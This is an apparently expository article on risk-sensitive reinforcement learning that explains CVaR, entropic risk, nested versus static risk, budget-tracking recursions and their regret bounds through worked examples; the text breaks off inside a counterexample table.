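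Past reward only multiplies the score of every continuation by the same positive number $e^{-\beta g}$, so it cannot change their order. The score is also an average over runs, so it satisfies independence.

The result is a recursion for the entropic risk measure, which Howard and Matheson introduced for MDPs in 1972:

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r_h(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta V_{h+1}(s')} \Big\}, \qquad V_{H+1}=0.$$

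It is the Bellman recursion, except that the entropic measure of the next state's value replaces the mean. If the reward is random and independent of the next state, as in the gamble, the reward's entropic measure replaces $r_h(s,a)$.

At β = 1, the risky option at step two is worth $-\ln\frac{1+e^{-3}}{2} \approx 0.64$, so the agent takes the safe 1. At β = 0.1, it is worth $-10\ln\frac{1+e^{-0.3}}{2} \approx 1.39$, so the agent gambles. The agent is indifferent at $\beta = \ln\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 0.48$. Above this value it always plays safe and below it always gambles, and both policies have a CVaR of 1.

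Exponential utility is convenient in this way, but its parameter β is hard to interpret. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, note that exponential utility approximates a trade-off between mean and variance only under certain conditions, and that it is harder to say when to use it if those conditions don't hold. The measure also depends on the units of reward, so an agent whose rewards are in cents needs a β 100 times smaller than one whose rewards are in euros to make the same choices.

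Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, avoid having to choose β in advance. They prove that the best policy changes only at certain values of β, which leaves a finite list of policies, and they give an algorithm that finds them all. The user can then pick from the list by a more familiar criterion. The entropic values also give a guarantee, because for every β > 0

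$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \;\ge\; \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) + \frac{\ln\alpha}{\beta}.$$

For the policy that always plays safe, β = 1 guarantees a CVaR of at least 0.87 at level 0.5, and the true value is 1. But the list contains only policies that ignore past reward, apart from ties at the switching values. For the gamble, the list contains two policies, and neither reaches 1.5.

### Which other objectives pass

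Very few risk measures can be optimised one step at a time. Marthe and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with a finite horizon and no discounting, dynamic programming (solving a problem by backward recursion) on the original state can exactly optimise only linear and exponential utilities. An increasing function of such a utility counts as the same objective because it ranks policies identically.

The proof begins with a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, by which any continuous objective that meets the independence condition ranks distributions by an expected utility $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$. Take an even chance of 0 or $h$, and let $\varphi(h)$ be the certain amount with the same expected utility. By the translation condition, the two must remain equal when one adds any $x$ to both:

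$$\tfrac12\big[f(x) + f(x+h)\big] = f\big(x+\varphi(h)\big).$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h=0$ gives $f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\,f'(x)$. The ratio $f''/f'$ is therefore constant, which is true only of linear and exponential functions. Economists measure risk aversion by $-f''/f'$, so the theorem rules out anyone whose risk aversion depends on how much they already have.

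The recursion still fails for CVaR if each state passes back the whole distribution of the reward to come instead of a single number, because the theorem covers that procedure too. In the gamble, the procedure has both exact distributions at step two, but it must keep one and discard the other. Choosing by CVaR, it keeps the certain 1. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the distributional methods as limited to problems that ordinary dynamic programming can solve, unless the state also includes a running total of the rewards.

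The theorem applies only to objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution, as measured by Wasserstein distance. The worst possible return does not vary continuously, because an outcome with a tiny probability can change it a lot. A recursion can still maximize it by valuing each action at its reward plus the value of the worst next state. VaR is not continuous either, but the recursion does not work for it because it fails the independence condition.

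### Evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one

For a fixed policy, a recursion can compute more than the mean and the entropic measure. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, asked which statistics of the return a recursion can compute exactly. They call a set of statistics *Bellman closed* if a formula that works in every MDP gives their values at a state-action pair from the reward, the discount factor and the same statistics at the next state-action pairs.

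The mean is Bellman closed. The variance alone is not, because it also depends on the differences between the mean returns of the possible next states, but the mean and variance together are. CVaR is not closed. A return that is always 0 and a return that is equally likely to be 0 or 3 both have a CVaR of 0 at level 0.5. If each is mixed equally with a branch that always returns 3, the mixtures have CVaRs of 0 and 1.5, so the CVaRs of the branches do not determine the CVaR of the whole. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that adding other statistics to a set of quantiles does not make it closed.

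Rowland and colleagues showed that, with discounting, the only closed finite sets of statistics of the form $\mathbb{E}[h(G)]$ are equivalent to the first few moments, meaning the averages of $G$, $G^2$ and so on. Without discounting, the set of averages of $G^\ell e^{\lambda G}$, for a fixed λ and every power ℓ up to some limit, is also closed.

An objective that can be evaluated step by step for a given policy cannot always be optimised that way. For example, the recursion for mean and variance gives the exact value of the mean minus a quarter of the variance for any given policy. At step two of the gamble, the safe option scores 1 on this objective and the risky one 0.94, so choosing the higher score at that step leads to always playing safe, for a total score of 1.75. Taking the risky option only after a reward of 0 at step one gives a higher total score, 1.83.

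For statistics that are not closed, an approximate evaluation is often good enough. One can store $N$ quantiles of the return at each state and update those. Marthe and colleagues proved that the resulting error in CVaR is at most

$$\frac{H\,\Delta}{2N\alpha},$$

where Δ is the width of the range of possible returns. In a chain of up to 70 steps with 1,000 quantiles, the errors grew with the square of the horizon, as the bound predicts, but were several times smaller. Doubling $N$ halves the bound. More quantiles do nothing for the choice of actions, though. Two quantiles are enough to represent each option in the gamble exactly, and a recursion that maximizes CVaR still picks the wrong policy.

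### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ, the return is the current reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\beta(r+\gamma X)}\big] = e^{-\beta r}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-(\beta\gamma) X}\big].$$

After one step, the agent should treat the future as if its risk parameter were $\beta\gamma$. After $t$ steps the parameter is $\beta\gamma^t$, so the agent becomes less cautious as the run goes on, because the remaining rewards are a smaller part of the discounted total. Dynamic programming still works if the risk parameter shrinks this way, but the best policy may depend on the step number even when the task never ends.

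*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates this with an example that Jaquette published in 1976. An agent chooses between two gambles every second step. The riskier one pays 0 or 4 with equal chance, and the safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. With discount factor γ = 1/2 and risk parameter β = 1, the best policy takes the safer gamble once and the riskier one every time after that. The riskier gamble is better whenever the risk parameter is below about 0.46, and by the second choice the parameter has fallen to 1/4.

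If the agent solves the problem again at its second choice, with β = 1 and discounting restarted from that moment, it faces the same situation as at the start. It therefore picks the cautious gamble again and abandons its plan. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if the original solution is still optimal when the problem is solved again later, after some outcomes are known.

### Nested risk

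CVaR has the same problem even without discounting. The plan worth 1.5 requires the agent to choose the risky option after receiving 0. But once it has received 0, the CVaR of what remains is 1 for the safe option and 0 for the risky one, so an agent that reconsiders will choose the safe option. If it does this every time, it ends up with a CVaR of 1.

A common way out is to change the objective. Static risk applies a risk measure ρ once, to the total return. Nested risk applies it at every step, to the value of what follows:

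$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \rho\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big] \Big\}.$$

This has the form of a Bellman recursion for any ρ. With discounting, a factor γ multiplies the second term. When ρ is CVaR at level 0.5, the agent in the gamble takes the safe option at step two regardless of what happened at step one. Step one adds a CVaR of 0, so the nested value is 1. The static CVaR of this policy is also 1, a third below the best static CVaR. The policy with the best static CVaR has a nested CVaR of 0, the lowest of any policy here.

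Without discounting, static and nested risk are identical for the entropic measure. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state this equivalence for a wider class of measures that includes CVaR, but the gamble is a counterexample, since its best static value is 1.5 and its best nested value is 1. With discounting, even the entropic versions differ. In Jaquette's example, the nested version applies β = 1 at every step, so its best policy always takes the cautious gamble. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the nested form always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and does not depend on the step number, which makes it easier to learn and store. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much simulator data it takes to learn such a policy.

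The main argument for nested risk measures is that they are consistent over time. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, require that if two streams of costs are identical until some later date, and the first is certain to be judged at least as good as the second from then on, then the first should not be judged worse today. They trained neural networks on nested measures for trading, hedging and steering a robot around obstacles. The argument is strongest where people will reassess the risk during the run and act on what they find, as a trading desk does. It is weaker for a program that carries out a fixed policy, because the program can stick to the plan worth 1.5.

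Requiring time consistency also leaves few risk measures to choose from. A theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer, discussed in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026), states that a risk measure must be entropic if it is time-consistent, depends only on the distribution of the final total and gives some weight to every possible loss. Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough for this result to hold. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) adds that the risk parameter must stay constant. Marthe and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion by studying algorithms. Combining CVaR with time consistency requires a score that depends on more than the distribution of the final total.

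A nested risk score depends on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose a policy that always gambles ends on 0, 2, 3 or 5 with equal chance. If a single draw settled the total, its CVaR at level 0.5 would be 1. Because the total is instead revealed in two stages, its nested CVaR is 0. This dependence on timing makes the nested score hard to explain to the people affected by the result. In *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, Delage (2025) lists being hard to interpret as the drawback of nested risk and being easy to interpret as the advantage of static risk. Marthe and colleagues go further in their work on entropic planning, saying that nested risk is usually quite a poor approximation of the static measure.

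Nested CVaR can also be far too cautious, because it averages over only the worst outcomes at every step. For the total of ten fair coin flips that each pay 0 or 1, the static CVaR at level 0.5 is 3.77. The nested CVaR at the same level counts only the worse result of each flip, so it is 0, a total that has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

A milder level for each step would make the agent less cautious, but it would not recover the best policy in the gamble. The nested agent always plays safe at levels below 0.75 and always gambles at levels above it. Adding the first reward to both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers, so it makes the same choice whether that reward was 0 or 2, and its static CVaR stays at 1.

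## Optimising the worst outcomes by tracking the reward collected so far

In the two-step gamble, the recursion with CVaR failed because it evaluated each branch separately. Step-by-step planning works if the agent minimises a different score and remembers one number about the past. This method comes from *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011). "Average value at risk" is another name for CVaR. The paper states its results for costs, which the formulas here convert to rewards.

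### CVaR as a shortfall

Choose a number $b$, the budget, and compare every run with it. A run with return $G$ falls short of the budget by $(b-G)_+$, where $x_+$ means the larger of $x$ and 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-G)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

To see why, raise $b$ by a small amount. The first term grows by that amount, and the expected shortfall grows by that amount times the probability of a return below $b$. Raising $b$ therefore pays as long as less than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs return less than $b$, so the best $b$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return, which is the VaR. At that budget, only runs in the worst fraction $\alpha$ fall short. Dividing the expected shortfall by $\alpha$ gives their average distance below $b$, and subtracting this from $b$ leaves their average return. (In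 finance, "expected shortfall" is often a name for CVaR itself. Here it means $\mathbb{E}[(b-G)_+]$.)

The best policy maximises this expression over policies as well as over $b$, and two maximisations can go in either order:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(b-G)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

For a fixed $b$, the task is now to minimise an average score over runs. This average satisfies the independence condition but not the translation condition, so past reward still matters. If the agent has collected $g$ and will collect a further $X$, its shortfall is $(b-g-X)_+$, so all it needs to know about past rewards is the remaining budget, $b-g$.

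### The procedure

1. Add the remaining budget $c$ to the state. It starts at $b$, and a reward of $r$ reduces it to $c-r$.
2. Solve backwards for the smallest expected shortfall $W_h(s,c)$ from each state and remaining budget:

$$W_h(s,c) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[W_{h+1}(s',\,c-r)\big], \qquad W_{H+1}(s,c) = c_+.$$

3. Find the initial budget $b$ that maximises $b - W_1(s_1,b)/\alpha$.

The agent then starts with that budget, subtracts each reward as it arrives, and looks up the best action for its current state, step and remaining budget. Bäuerle and Ott proved that no policy does better, even one that uses the full history.

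For the last step of the gamble, where the agent chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3, the backward solution is:

| Remaining budget $c$ | Expected shortfall, safe | Expected shortfall, risky | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | 0 | either |
| above 0, up to 1 | 0 | $c/2$ | safe |
| between 1 and 2 | $c-1$ | $c/2$ | safe |
| exactly 2 | 1 | 1 | either |
| above 2, up to 3 | $c-1$ | $c/2$ | risky |
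| above 3 | $c-1$ | $c-1.5$ | risky |

If the remaining budget is 0 or less, the agent cannot fall short, so all actions are equally good. If the budget is above 3, the agent always falls short, so minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising expected reward.

Step one pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, so each initial budget leads to two remaining budgets. At level 0.5, the search gives:

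| Initial budget $b$ | Action after 0 | Action after 2 | Expected shortfall $W$ | $b - W/0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | either | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | either | either | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | risky | safe | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | risky | either | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | risky | risky | 2.5 | 0 |

The best budget is 3. If the first reward is 0, the remaining budget is 3, so the agent gambles and has an expected shortfall of 1.5. If the first reward is 2, the remaining budget is 1, so the agent takes the safe option, whose reward of 1 leaves no shortfall. The average shortfall is 0.75, and the CVaR is $3 - 0.75/0.5 = 1.5$, the best that any policy can achieve.

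This also explains why an agent that has collected 0 should gamble here but play safe in a version where step one gives either −2 or 0. The best initial budget in that version is 1, so the agent has 1 left to cover instead of 3. The initial budget differs because it depends on the reward in the other branch.

The backward solution does not involve $\alpha$, so the same solution works for every risk level. For levels below 0.375, the best initial budget in the gamble is 1, and the agent plays safe after 0. The best budget is 3 between 0.375 and 0.875, and 5 above 0.875, where the agent always gambles.

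### Sticking to the plan

Bäuerle and Ott point out that CVaR's time inconsistency disappears if the agent keeps the budget fixed instead of the risk level. After a first reward of 0, an agent that solves the problem again with its remaining budget of 3 still gambles. Bäuerle and Ott also suggest that a decision maker could choose $b$ directly to express risk aversion, which would remove the need to search over budgets. A pension saver, for instance, may find it easier to name an amount they need than a fraction of bad outcomes to average over.

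If the user does specify $\alpha$, a search over budgets can stop too early. For any one policy, $b - \mathbb{E}[(b-G)_+]/\alpha$ is concave in $b$, but the best policy changes with $b$, so the maximum over policies need not be concave. In the gamble, this maximum equals 1 for every budget from 1 to 2 and then rises to 1.5. A search that starts low and stops when the value no longer improves would return the policy that plays safe after 0, which has a CVaR of 1. Evaluating a grid of budgets avoids this problem. Changing $b$ by $\delta$ changes the value by at most $\delta/\alpha$, so the best value on a fine enough grid is close to the true maximum.

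Bäuerle and Ott tested the method on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, each of which she wins with probability 0.8. Before each round she chooses how many units to bet, and she wins or loses that amount. When they maximised the average over the worst 87.7% of outcomes, the best policy was to bet everything every time, which yields 160 units about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. For the worst 2.5%, the best policy was never to bet. Percentages in between gave intermediate policies. For the worst 50.8%, the best policy had a CVaR of about 12.3 in 100,000 simulated games, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for always betting everything.

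### What goes wrong in practice

The casino has a convenient feature, which is that every reward is a whole number and there is no discounting. The remaining budget is then a whole number too, and a table can hold every case. With arbitrary rewards, the budget can take a different value on almost every path. Discounting makes this worse. The return from the next step onwards counts only $\gamma$ times as much, so the budget has to grow to compensate:

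$$c' = \frac{c-r}{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a budget of 1 that the agent makes no progress on grows to 194 after 50 steps.

Learning by trial and error is also difficult because the recursion has no per-step cost and the shortfall appears only at the end of the run. The agent must then work out which of its many actions caused the shortfall. If the task never ends, the agent never observes the shortfall.

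Such tasks are usually solved by starting from a table of zeros and applying the recursion until the table stops changing. This fails with discounting, where the recursion becomes $W(s,c) = \min_a \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s',(c-r)/\gamma)]$. A table of zeros already satisfies this equation, so the procedure stops immediately, which would mean that no policy ever falls short. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) proves that zero is the only bounded solution.

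The true shortfall is also a solution, but it is unbounded, since it grows with the budget. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence proof therefore covers only functions of a certain shape, including the natural starting point $c_+$. A table or a neural network can easily leave that class. Suppose a task pays nothing, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the table stops at a budget of 100. The correct entry for 100 is 100, because the agent will fall short by the whole amount. Updating it requires the entry for $100/0.9 \approx 111$, which does not exist. If the program uses the entry for 100 instead, each update multiplies that entry by 0.9, and it shrinks to zero. Every smaller positive budget eventually grows to 100, so those entries also shrink to zero.

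### Rewarding each reduction of the shortfall

Muni and colleagues repair the method by changing what the agent adds up. After each step, it receives

$$\tilde r = c_+ - (c-r)_+,$$

which is the amount by which the step's reward $r$ reduces the outstanding shortfall. Since $\gamma\,(c')_+ = (c-r)_+$, what one step subtracts, the next step adds back. The discounted sum over a whole run is therefore

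$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r_t = b_+ - (b-G)_+.$$

For a given initial budget, $b_+$ is a constant, so maximising this sum is exactly the same as minimising the shortfall.

In the gamble with an initial budget of 3, a first reward of 2 now earns a signal of 2 immediately, and the safe 1 that follows earns another 1. If the first reward is 0, the gamble earns a signal of 0 or 3. The average total signal is 2.25, which is the initial budget minus the expected shortfall of 0.75. If a reward exceeds the remaining budget, the signal equals the remaining budget, so an agent with a remaining budget of 1 would earn a signal of 1 from a reward of 3.

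Muni and colleagues also give an example with $\gamma = 0.5$ and an initial budget of 0, in which the agent receives rewards of 1, −3 and 1 and no further rewards. The original method gives no signal at any step. The new signals are 0, −1 and 1. The first reward creates a surplus, the −3 uses up that surplus and creates a shortfall, and the last reward reduces the shortfall.

The new values are bounded, because if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, neither the discounted return nor the improvement in the shortfall can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. Muni and colleagues prove that the new recursion is a contraction on all bounded functions, meaning that each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by at most $\gamma$. It therefore converges to the correct values from any bounded starting point, including a table of zeros. Budgets outside the range of possible returns need no entries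 of their own. If the budget is anywhere below the worst possible return, the choice of action makes no difference, and if it is anywhere above the best possible return, the agent should maximise expected return.

A grid still has to replace the continuous budget inside that range. For rewards that are never positive, Muni and colleagues prove that rounding the budget consistently one way gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and rounding it the other way gives an upper bound. (Subtracting a constant from every reward makes them non-positive without changing the best policy.) With grid spacing $\Delta$, each bound is within

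$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the true value, and the policy from the lower bound does at least as well as that bound promises.

The guarantee becomes weak for small $\alpha$. The experiment used $\gamma = 0.9$ and 5,000 grid points covering budgets from −110 to 110, so $\Delta$ was about 0.044. The formula gives a maximum error of 0.4 at $\alpha = 1$, 4 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 40 at $\alpha = 0.01$, in a task where every return lies between −100 and 0. The real errors may be much smaller, and computing both bounds shows the actual gap between them. In the experiment, this gap closed as the grid became finer.

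In the task, a robot drives to a goal on a 4-by-5 grid. Each step gives a reward of −1, or −10 if it leads into a crater, and the robot moves in the intended direction three quarters of the time. Muni and colleagues solved the task by value iteration, which uses known transition probabilities, and by Q-learning, which learns from experience. Their Q-learning uses each observed step to update the entries for all 5,000 budgets, because the next budget can be calculated once the reward is known. They trained it for 75,000 episodes with each of 10 random seeds and evaluated each risk level on 10,000 runs.

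As $\alpha$ fell, the robot took a longer route and entered craters less often. At small $\alpha$, both methods had a better CVaR than the policy that maximises expected return. The two methods agreed closely except at $\alpha$ around 0.5 to 0.6, where the preferred route changes and the Q-learning results varied more. The comparison was with a risk-neutral policy, so it does not measure how much faster an agent learns from the new signal than from a shortfall at the end.

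Muni and colleagues also describe an alternative by Kim and Min, *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (2026), which recovers a recursion for static CVaR by learning two functions, a tail value and a tail probability. The tail probability gives how much of the tail a branch contributes, which the branch's CVaR leaves out. According to Muni and colleagues, the drawbacks are having to learn two functions and a restriction to tasks with a fixed number of steps.

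### Other objectives with the same memory

Tracking the remaining budget also helps optimise objectives other than CVaR. Ávila Pires and colleagues track the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it *stock*. The stock starts at a value the user chooses, and rewards are added to it. For each state and stock, their method computes the whole distribution of the future return. It then picks the action whose distribution scores best once the stock is added.

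Stock removes the translation condition, so this kind of distributional dynamic programming is no longer limited to linear and exponential utilities. A version of the independence condition remains. With discounting, multiplying all outcomes by $\gamma$ must also leave the ranking of distributions unchanged. For tasks that never end, the proofs further require that a small change in the return distribution, in Wasserstein distance, causes at most a proportionally small change in the score. The guarantees cover these cases:

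| Objective | Fixed horizon, no discounting | Fixed horizon, discounting | No fixed end, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall below a budget | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected distance from a target return | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected squared distance from a target | yes | yes | no |
| Probability of exceeding a target | yes | yes | no |
| Exponential utility | yes | no | no |
| CVaR, used directly to choose actions | no | no | no |
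| Wasserstein distance from a spread-out return distribution | no | no | no |

Under discounting, exponential utility loses its guarantee because the right degree of caution depends on the step number, which cannot be determined from the stock. Adding the step number to the state solves this for a fixed horizon.

Maximising the probability of exceeding a target can fail in a task with no fixed end. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent whose objective is to maximise the probability of a positive return. At each step, it can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting one more step never reduces that probability as long as the agent eventually takes the reward, so the algorithm can choose to wait at every step, and the agent then never collects anything.

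CVaR effectively appears in the table twice, because the method can optimise it through the shortfall but cannot use CVaR itself to choose actions. The objective in the last row has no similar workaround. If the desired distribution is an even chance of 0 or 1, then always returning 0 and always returning 1 are each at a distance of 0.5 from it, but an even mixture of the two matches it exactly. This violates the independence condition, which matters for imitators that try to reproduce an expert's return distribution.

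Ávila Pires and colleagues show that ordinary dynamic programming also works for the discounted objectives their theorems cover, with the right per-step reward. Applying their general formula to the shortfall gives exactly the reward signal that Muni and colleagues analysed a year later. Keramati and Gutkin had used a reward of the same form in 2011 to model how animals keep their internal state near a set point. Optimising CVaR therefore does not require learning whole return distributions. The advantage of learning a distribution is that it can be scored under many objectives.

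Their accuracy guarantee for CVaR needs a correction. They state that if a policy's expected shortfall is within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every budget, and the search over budgets uses steps of $\varepsilon$, then its CVaR is within $4\varepsilon$ of the best. But the shortfall formula divides by $\alpha$, which magnifies errors. Compare a policy that always returns 1 with one that returns 0 in a tenth of runs and 1 in the rest. Their expected shortfalls never differ by more than 0.1, but their CVaRs at level 0.1 are 1 and 0. To keep the CVaR error within a given size, a practitioner should therefore aim for a shortfall error $\alpha$ times that size.

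### One network, many targets

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a deep-learning agent, DηN (pronounced "din"), by adding the stock as an input to an existing network that predicts quantiles of the return. They varied the initial stock during training, so that a single trained agent could pursue different goals.

In one 4-by-4 grid, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, and it aimed for a target return. Over 30 training runs and eight targets between −8 and 7, the average error never exceeded 0.15. With a target of 7, the average return was 6.95.

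A second grid tested CVaR. The agent could go to a safe cell worth 1 or to a cell worth 3, which it could reach only through a cell that gave a reward of −2 half the time. It chose the safe cell at low risk levels and the cell worth 3 more often as the level rose. However, the test was mild because even an unlucky trip to the cell worth 3 returns about 0.99, so a cautious agent loses almost nothing by choosing it over the safe cell.

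Some runs returned zero, which is a poor result at any risk level. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the estimated returns and initial stock. If the agent wrongly estimates it has already covered its budget, every action appears to have zero shortfall, and it picks one at random. Meanwhile, discounting inflates the real remaining budget until no future reward can cover it. Breaking ties in favour of the higher expected return would at least steer the agent towards collecting more reward.

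They also trained DηN on the Atari game Pong, where a single agent could reach various scores on request. This shows that the extra input works with a large network and image inputs. The experiment provides little evidence about avoiding rare disasters, because it tested only whether the agent could hit target scores.

### The cost of learning in an unknown environment

The backward solution requires the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them while acting will follow some poor policies. Learning theorists evaluate such an agent by its regret, which is the gap between the best CVaR and the CVaR of the policy in use, summed over $K$ episodes.

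Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, analyse the CVaR-UCBVI algorithm. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from the data so far and solves the shortfall recursion backwards. It subtracts a bonus from the estimated shortfall of rarely tried actions, which encourages the agent to explore them. It then picks the best initial budget and runs the resulting policy. The budget adds little to the difficulty of exploring because the algorithm assumes that the reward distributions are known, so it does not have to learn how the budget changes.

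With $S$ states, $A$ actions and returns between 0 and 1, the regret grows no faster than

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{SAK},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as $K$ grows. This improved on a bound by Bastani and colleagues (2022) by a factor of $S\sqrt{H}$. If every policy's return has a continuous distribution with a density that stays above some positive minimum, the bound improves to $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$. Wang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat this second rate in the worst case.

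Caution slows learning because the tail contains few runs and small differences in it can change CVaR a lot. Suppose one action returns 0 in 10% of runs and another in 9%, and both return 1 otherwise. At level 0.1, their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1. To detect this difference, the agent must distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 9%, which takes thousands of trials. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the number of episodes that guarantee a given average regret under the better bound, and quadruples it under the general bound.

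The continuity assumption rules out the gamble and any other task with finitely many possible returns. Wang and colleagues left open whether the better rate also holds for such tasks. To run the algorithm in practice, they round rewards to a grid, which keeps the same regret rate. The computing time then grows with the square of the number of episodes.

The bounds describe how regret grows, but they are far too loose to predict how many episodes a particular task needs. For a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, at level 0.1, the main term of the general bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first three billion episodes. This calculation uses the published constants and allows a 5% chance that the bound fails.

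## Why tracking a risk level instead gives wrong answers

The remaining budget can be any real number, and discounting can make it grow without limit. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposed that the agent instead track a risk level between 0 and 1, updated at every transition. The same grid of levels works for any task, however large its rewards, and one computation seems to give the best policy for every starting level. Several research groups built on this idea before *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that tracking a risk level can give the wrong value and the wrong policy. Methods that track the budget do not have this flaw, and recent work such as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) still uses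 them.

### CVaR as a worst case

The method starts from another formula for CVaR, its dual form. Imagine an adversary who can make some outcomes more likely and others less likely, as long as no outcome becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. CVaR is the lowest mean return that the adversary can bring about:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\xi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[\xi\, G] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1\Big\}.$$

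The weight $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. The adversary lowers the mean the most by giving the maximum weight $1/\alpha$ to the worst outcomes until the reweighted probabilities sum to 1, so only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes counts. In the two-step gamble, the best policy at level 0.5 returns 0 in a quarter of runs and 3 in the rest. Doubling the probability of 0 to one half lowers the mean from 2.25 to 1.5, which is the CVaR.

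Chow and colleagues use this form to show that a policy with a good CVaR also has a good mean return when the transition probabilities are wrong, provided the errors make no run more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. This limit applies to the whole run, whereas nested CVaR allows errors up to this factor at every step.

### Dividing the worst runs among branches

Suppose the policy is fixed and the first transition leads to state $s$ with probability $p_s$. Pflug and Pichler proved that

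$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{y_s}(G \mid s), \qquad y_s = \frac{\alpha\,\zeta_s}{p_s} \le 1,$$

where $\zeta_s$ is the probability that the adversary gives to branch $s$. Once the adversary has settled these probabilities, the worst it can do inside a branch is that branch's CVaR at level $y_s$. This level is the share of the branch's runs that belong to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all runs. Nested CVaR applies the same level to every branch, whereas this formula gives each branch its own level and so recovers the CVaR of the whole.

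To choose actions as well as evaluate them, Chow and colleagues added a maximum at every step:

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

The weights $\xi$ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and average to 1. After a move to $s'$, the risk level becomes $y\,\xi(s')$. According to their theorems, $V(s,\alpha)$ is the best CVaR any policy can achieve from $s$, and a fine enough grid of levels approximates it as closely as desired.

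The recursion does give the right value, 1.5, for the two-step gamble. It also did well in an experiment by Chow and colleagues, in which a simulated vehicle crossed a map of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles. They used 21 risk levels, and the computation took about two hours. They then shifted obstacles at random and ran each policy 400 times. The policy for risk level 0.11 failed 5 times, and the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times. In successful runs, the cost of the 0.11 policy was only about 4% higher. These counts come from running the policies, so the flaw in the theory does not affect them. But comparing only with a risk-neutral policy cannot show whether some other policy has a better CVaR.

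### A counterexample with one decision

In the example by Hau and colleagues, a run starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In $s_2$ the return is always 10. In $s_1$ the agent chooses between a safe action that returns 0 and a risky one that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level is 0.5.

If the agent plays safe, the worst half of all runs returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it takes the risk, 20% of all runs return −50, 50% return 10 and 30% return 100. The worst half then contains all the runs at −50 and some of those at 10, and the CVaR is

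$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14.$$

Choosing at random between the two actions does not help, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The recursion gives 4.

The table shows where the 4 comes from. In each row, the adversary assigns a different probability to $s_1$. The assigned probability is also the risk level in $s_1$, because $\alpha$ and the true probability of $s_1$ are both 0.5.

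| Probability given to $s_1$ | Value if safe | Value if risky | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | **−14** | 6 |
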